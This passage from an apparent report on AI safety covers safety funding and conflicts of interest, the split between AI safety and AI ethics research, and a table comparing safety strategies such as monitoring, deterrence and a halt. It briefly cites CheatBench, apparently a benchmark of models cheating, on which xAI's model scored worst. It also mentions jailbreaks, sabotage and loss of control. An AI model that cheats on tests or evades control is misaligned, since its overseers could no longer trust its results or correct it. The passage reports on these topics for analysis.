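This dependence could grow. TNW, a technology news site, reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away a tenth each year and 1% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $370 million a year, almost as much as Coefficient gave in 2025. TNW warns that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on the value of frontier AI companies. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split that has already opened between Anthropic and the safety movement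 that helped create it.

Some funders try to limit these conflicts. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient says that if it gets shares by investing in AI companies, it donates them by default to a malaria charity, so that it does not profit from the policies it funds.

Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, has advised Musk's company xAI for a symbolic one-dollar salary and no shares. This tie matters because CAIS organised the MisAnthropic Statement against one of xAI's main competitors. The tie does not appear to have affected CheatBench, where xAI's model had the worst score.

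### Whether catastrophic risk distracts from present harms

Safety work also competes with research on AI ethics, which deals with harms such as biased decisions, unfair treatment of workers and systems that nobody can hold to account. Some ethics researchers make what Roytburg and Miller call the "distraction argument", that concern about speculative disasters takes money, talent and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Some engineers, in turn, complain that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to guide the design of a model.

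Roytburg and Miller found that AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely work together. Of 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, only 609 used terms from both fields. Among researchers with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. Just 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, so those connections depend on a few researchers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied how 3,555 papers treat the other field:

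| Treatment of the other field | Papers |
|---|---|
| Disengagement | 95.4% |
| Coexistence, with separate agendas | 72 papers |
| Attempts to connect the two | 59 papers |
| Open confrontation | 32 papers |

Ethics papers were more likely to be confrontational, and safety papers were more likely to try to connect the fields. The 95.4% figure probably overstates the hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a refusal to engage, but a paper could be counted as disengaged for not mentioning the other field, and a paper about a narrow technical problem may have no reason to mention it. The researchers also relied on a language model to score the papers.

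Neither study tests whether one field takes resources from the other. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics, so safety had not crowded ethics out of these 12 conferences, though two of them specialise in ethics. To test the argument properly, researchers would need to know what donors, politicians and journalists would have done if they had not focused on safety. A donor who cares about human extinction might have funded work on pandemics rather than on biased software. The argument is more plausible for politicians, because they have limited time for AI bills.

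Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in both fields worry about opaque systems, results that others cannot reproduce, and weak governance. An outside auditor with real access to a model could look for both discrimination and sabotage.

### The strategies side by side

| Strategy | How it would reduce risk | Main evidence | Who pays | Why not ordinary commercial development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
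| CAIS's research | Improves safety without adding to capabilities | Experiments and benchmarks, mostly on existing models | Donors and research grants | Companies neglect safety work that does not sell |
| Deterrence between states | Threatens sabotage against a bid for superintelligence | Analogies with nuclear and cyber conflict | Governments, if they adopt it | Commercial and national races could end in war or loss of control |
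| Anthropic | Studies frontier models and raises rivals' standards | Rivals copied its safety framework, but it dropped its promise to pause | Customers and investors | Someone will build powerful AI, so careful companies should lead |
| OpenAI | Finds and fixes faults through gradual release | Better resistance to jailbreaks, but a serious failure in internal tests | Customers and investors | Society needs time to adapt to each generation of models |
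| Google DeepMind | Combines safer training, monitoring and security | Debate experiments with mixed results, and a disputed safety case | Google | Developers cannot wait for severe harm before they act |
| LawZero | Uses a predictor without goals to check other systems | A theorem with quantities that nobody can yet calculate | Donors, with Canadian support planned | Normal training may create goals that nobody chose |
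| ARIA | Proves that systems stay within agreed limits | Verified software, mostly from outside the programme | British taxpayers | Tests cannot cover every situation |
| Outside evaluators | Find dangers and check developers' claims | METR found errors and omissions in Anthropic's reports | Donors and governments, with free access from developers | Developers have a financial interest in good results |
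| Pacing | Gives safety work time to keep up | Models suggest that short waits buy weeks or months | Developers through lost time, and people who wait longer for AI's benefits | Competition pushes everyone to move too fast |
| A halt | Stops superintelligence until people can control it | Current alignment failures and partial precedents in arms control | Donors fund the campaigns, and society gives up some benefits of AI | A single failure could be final |
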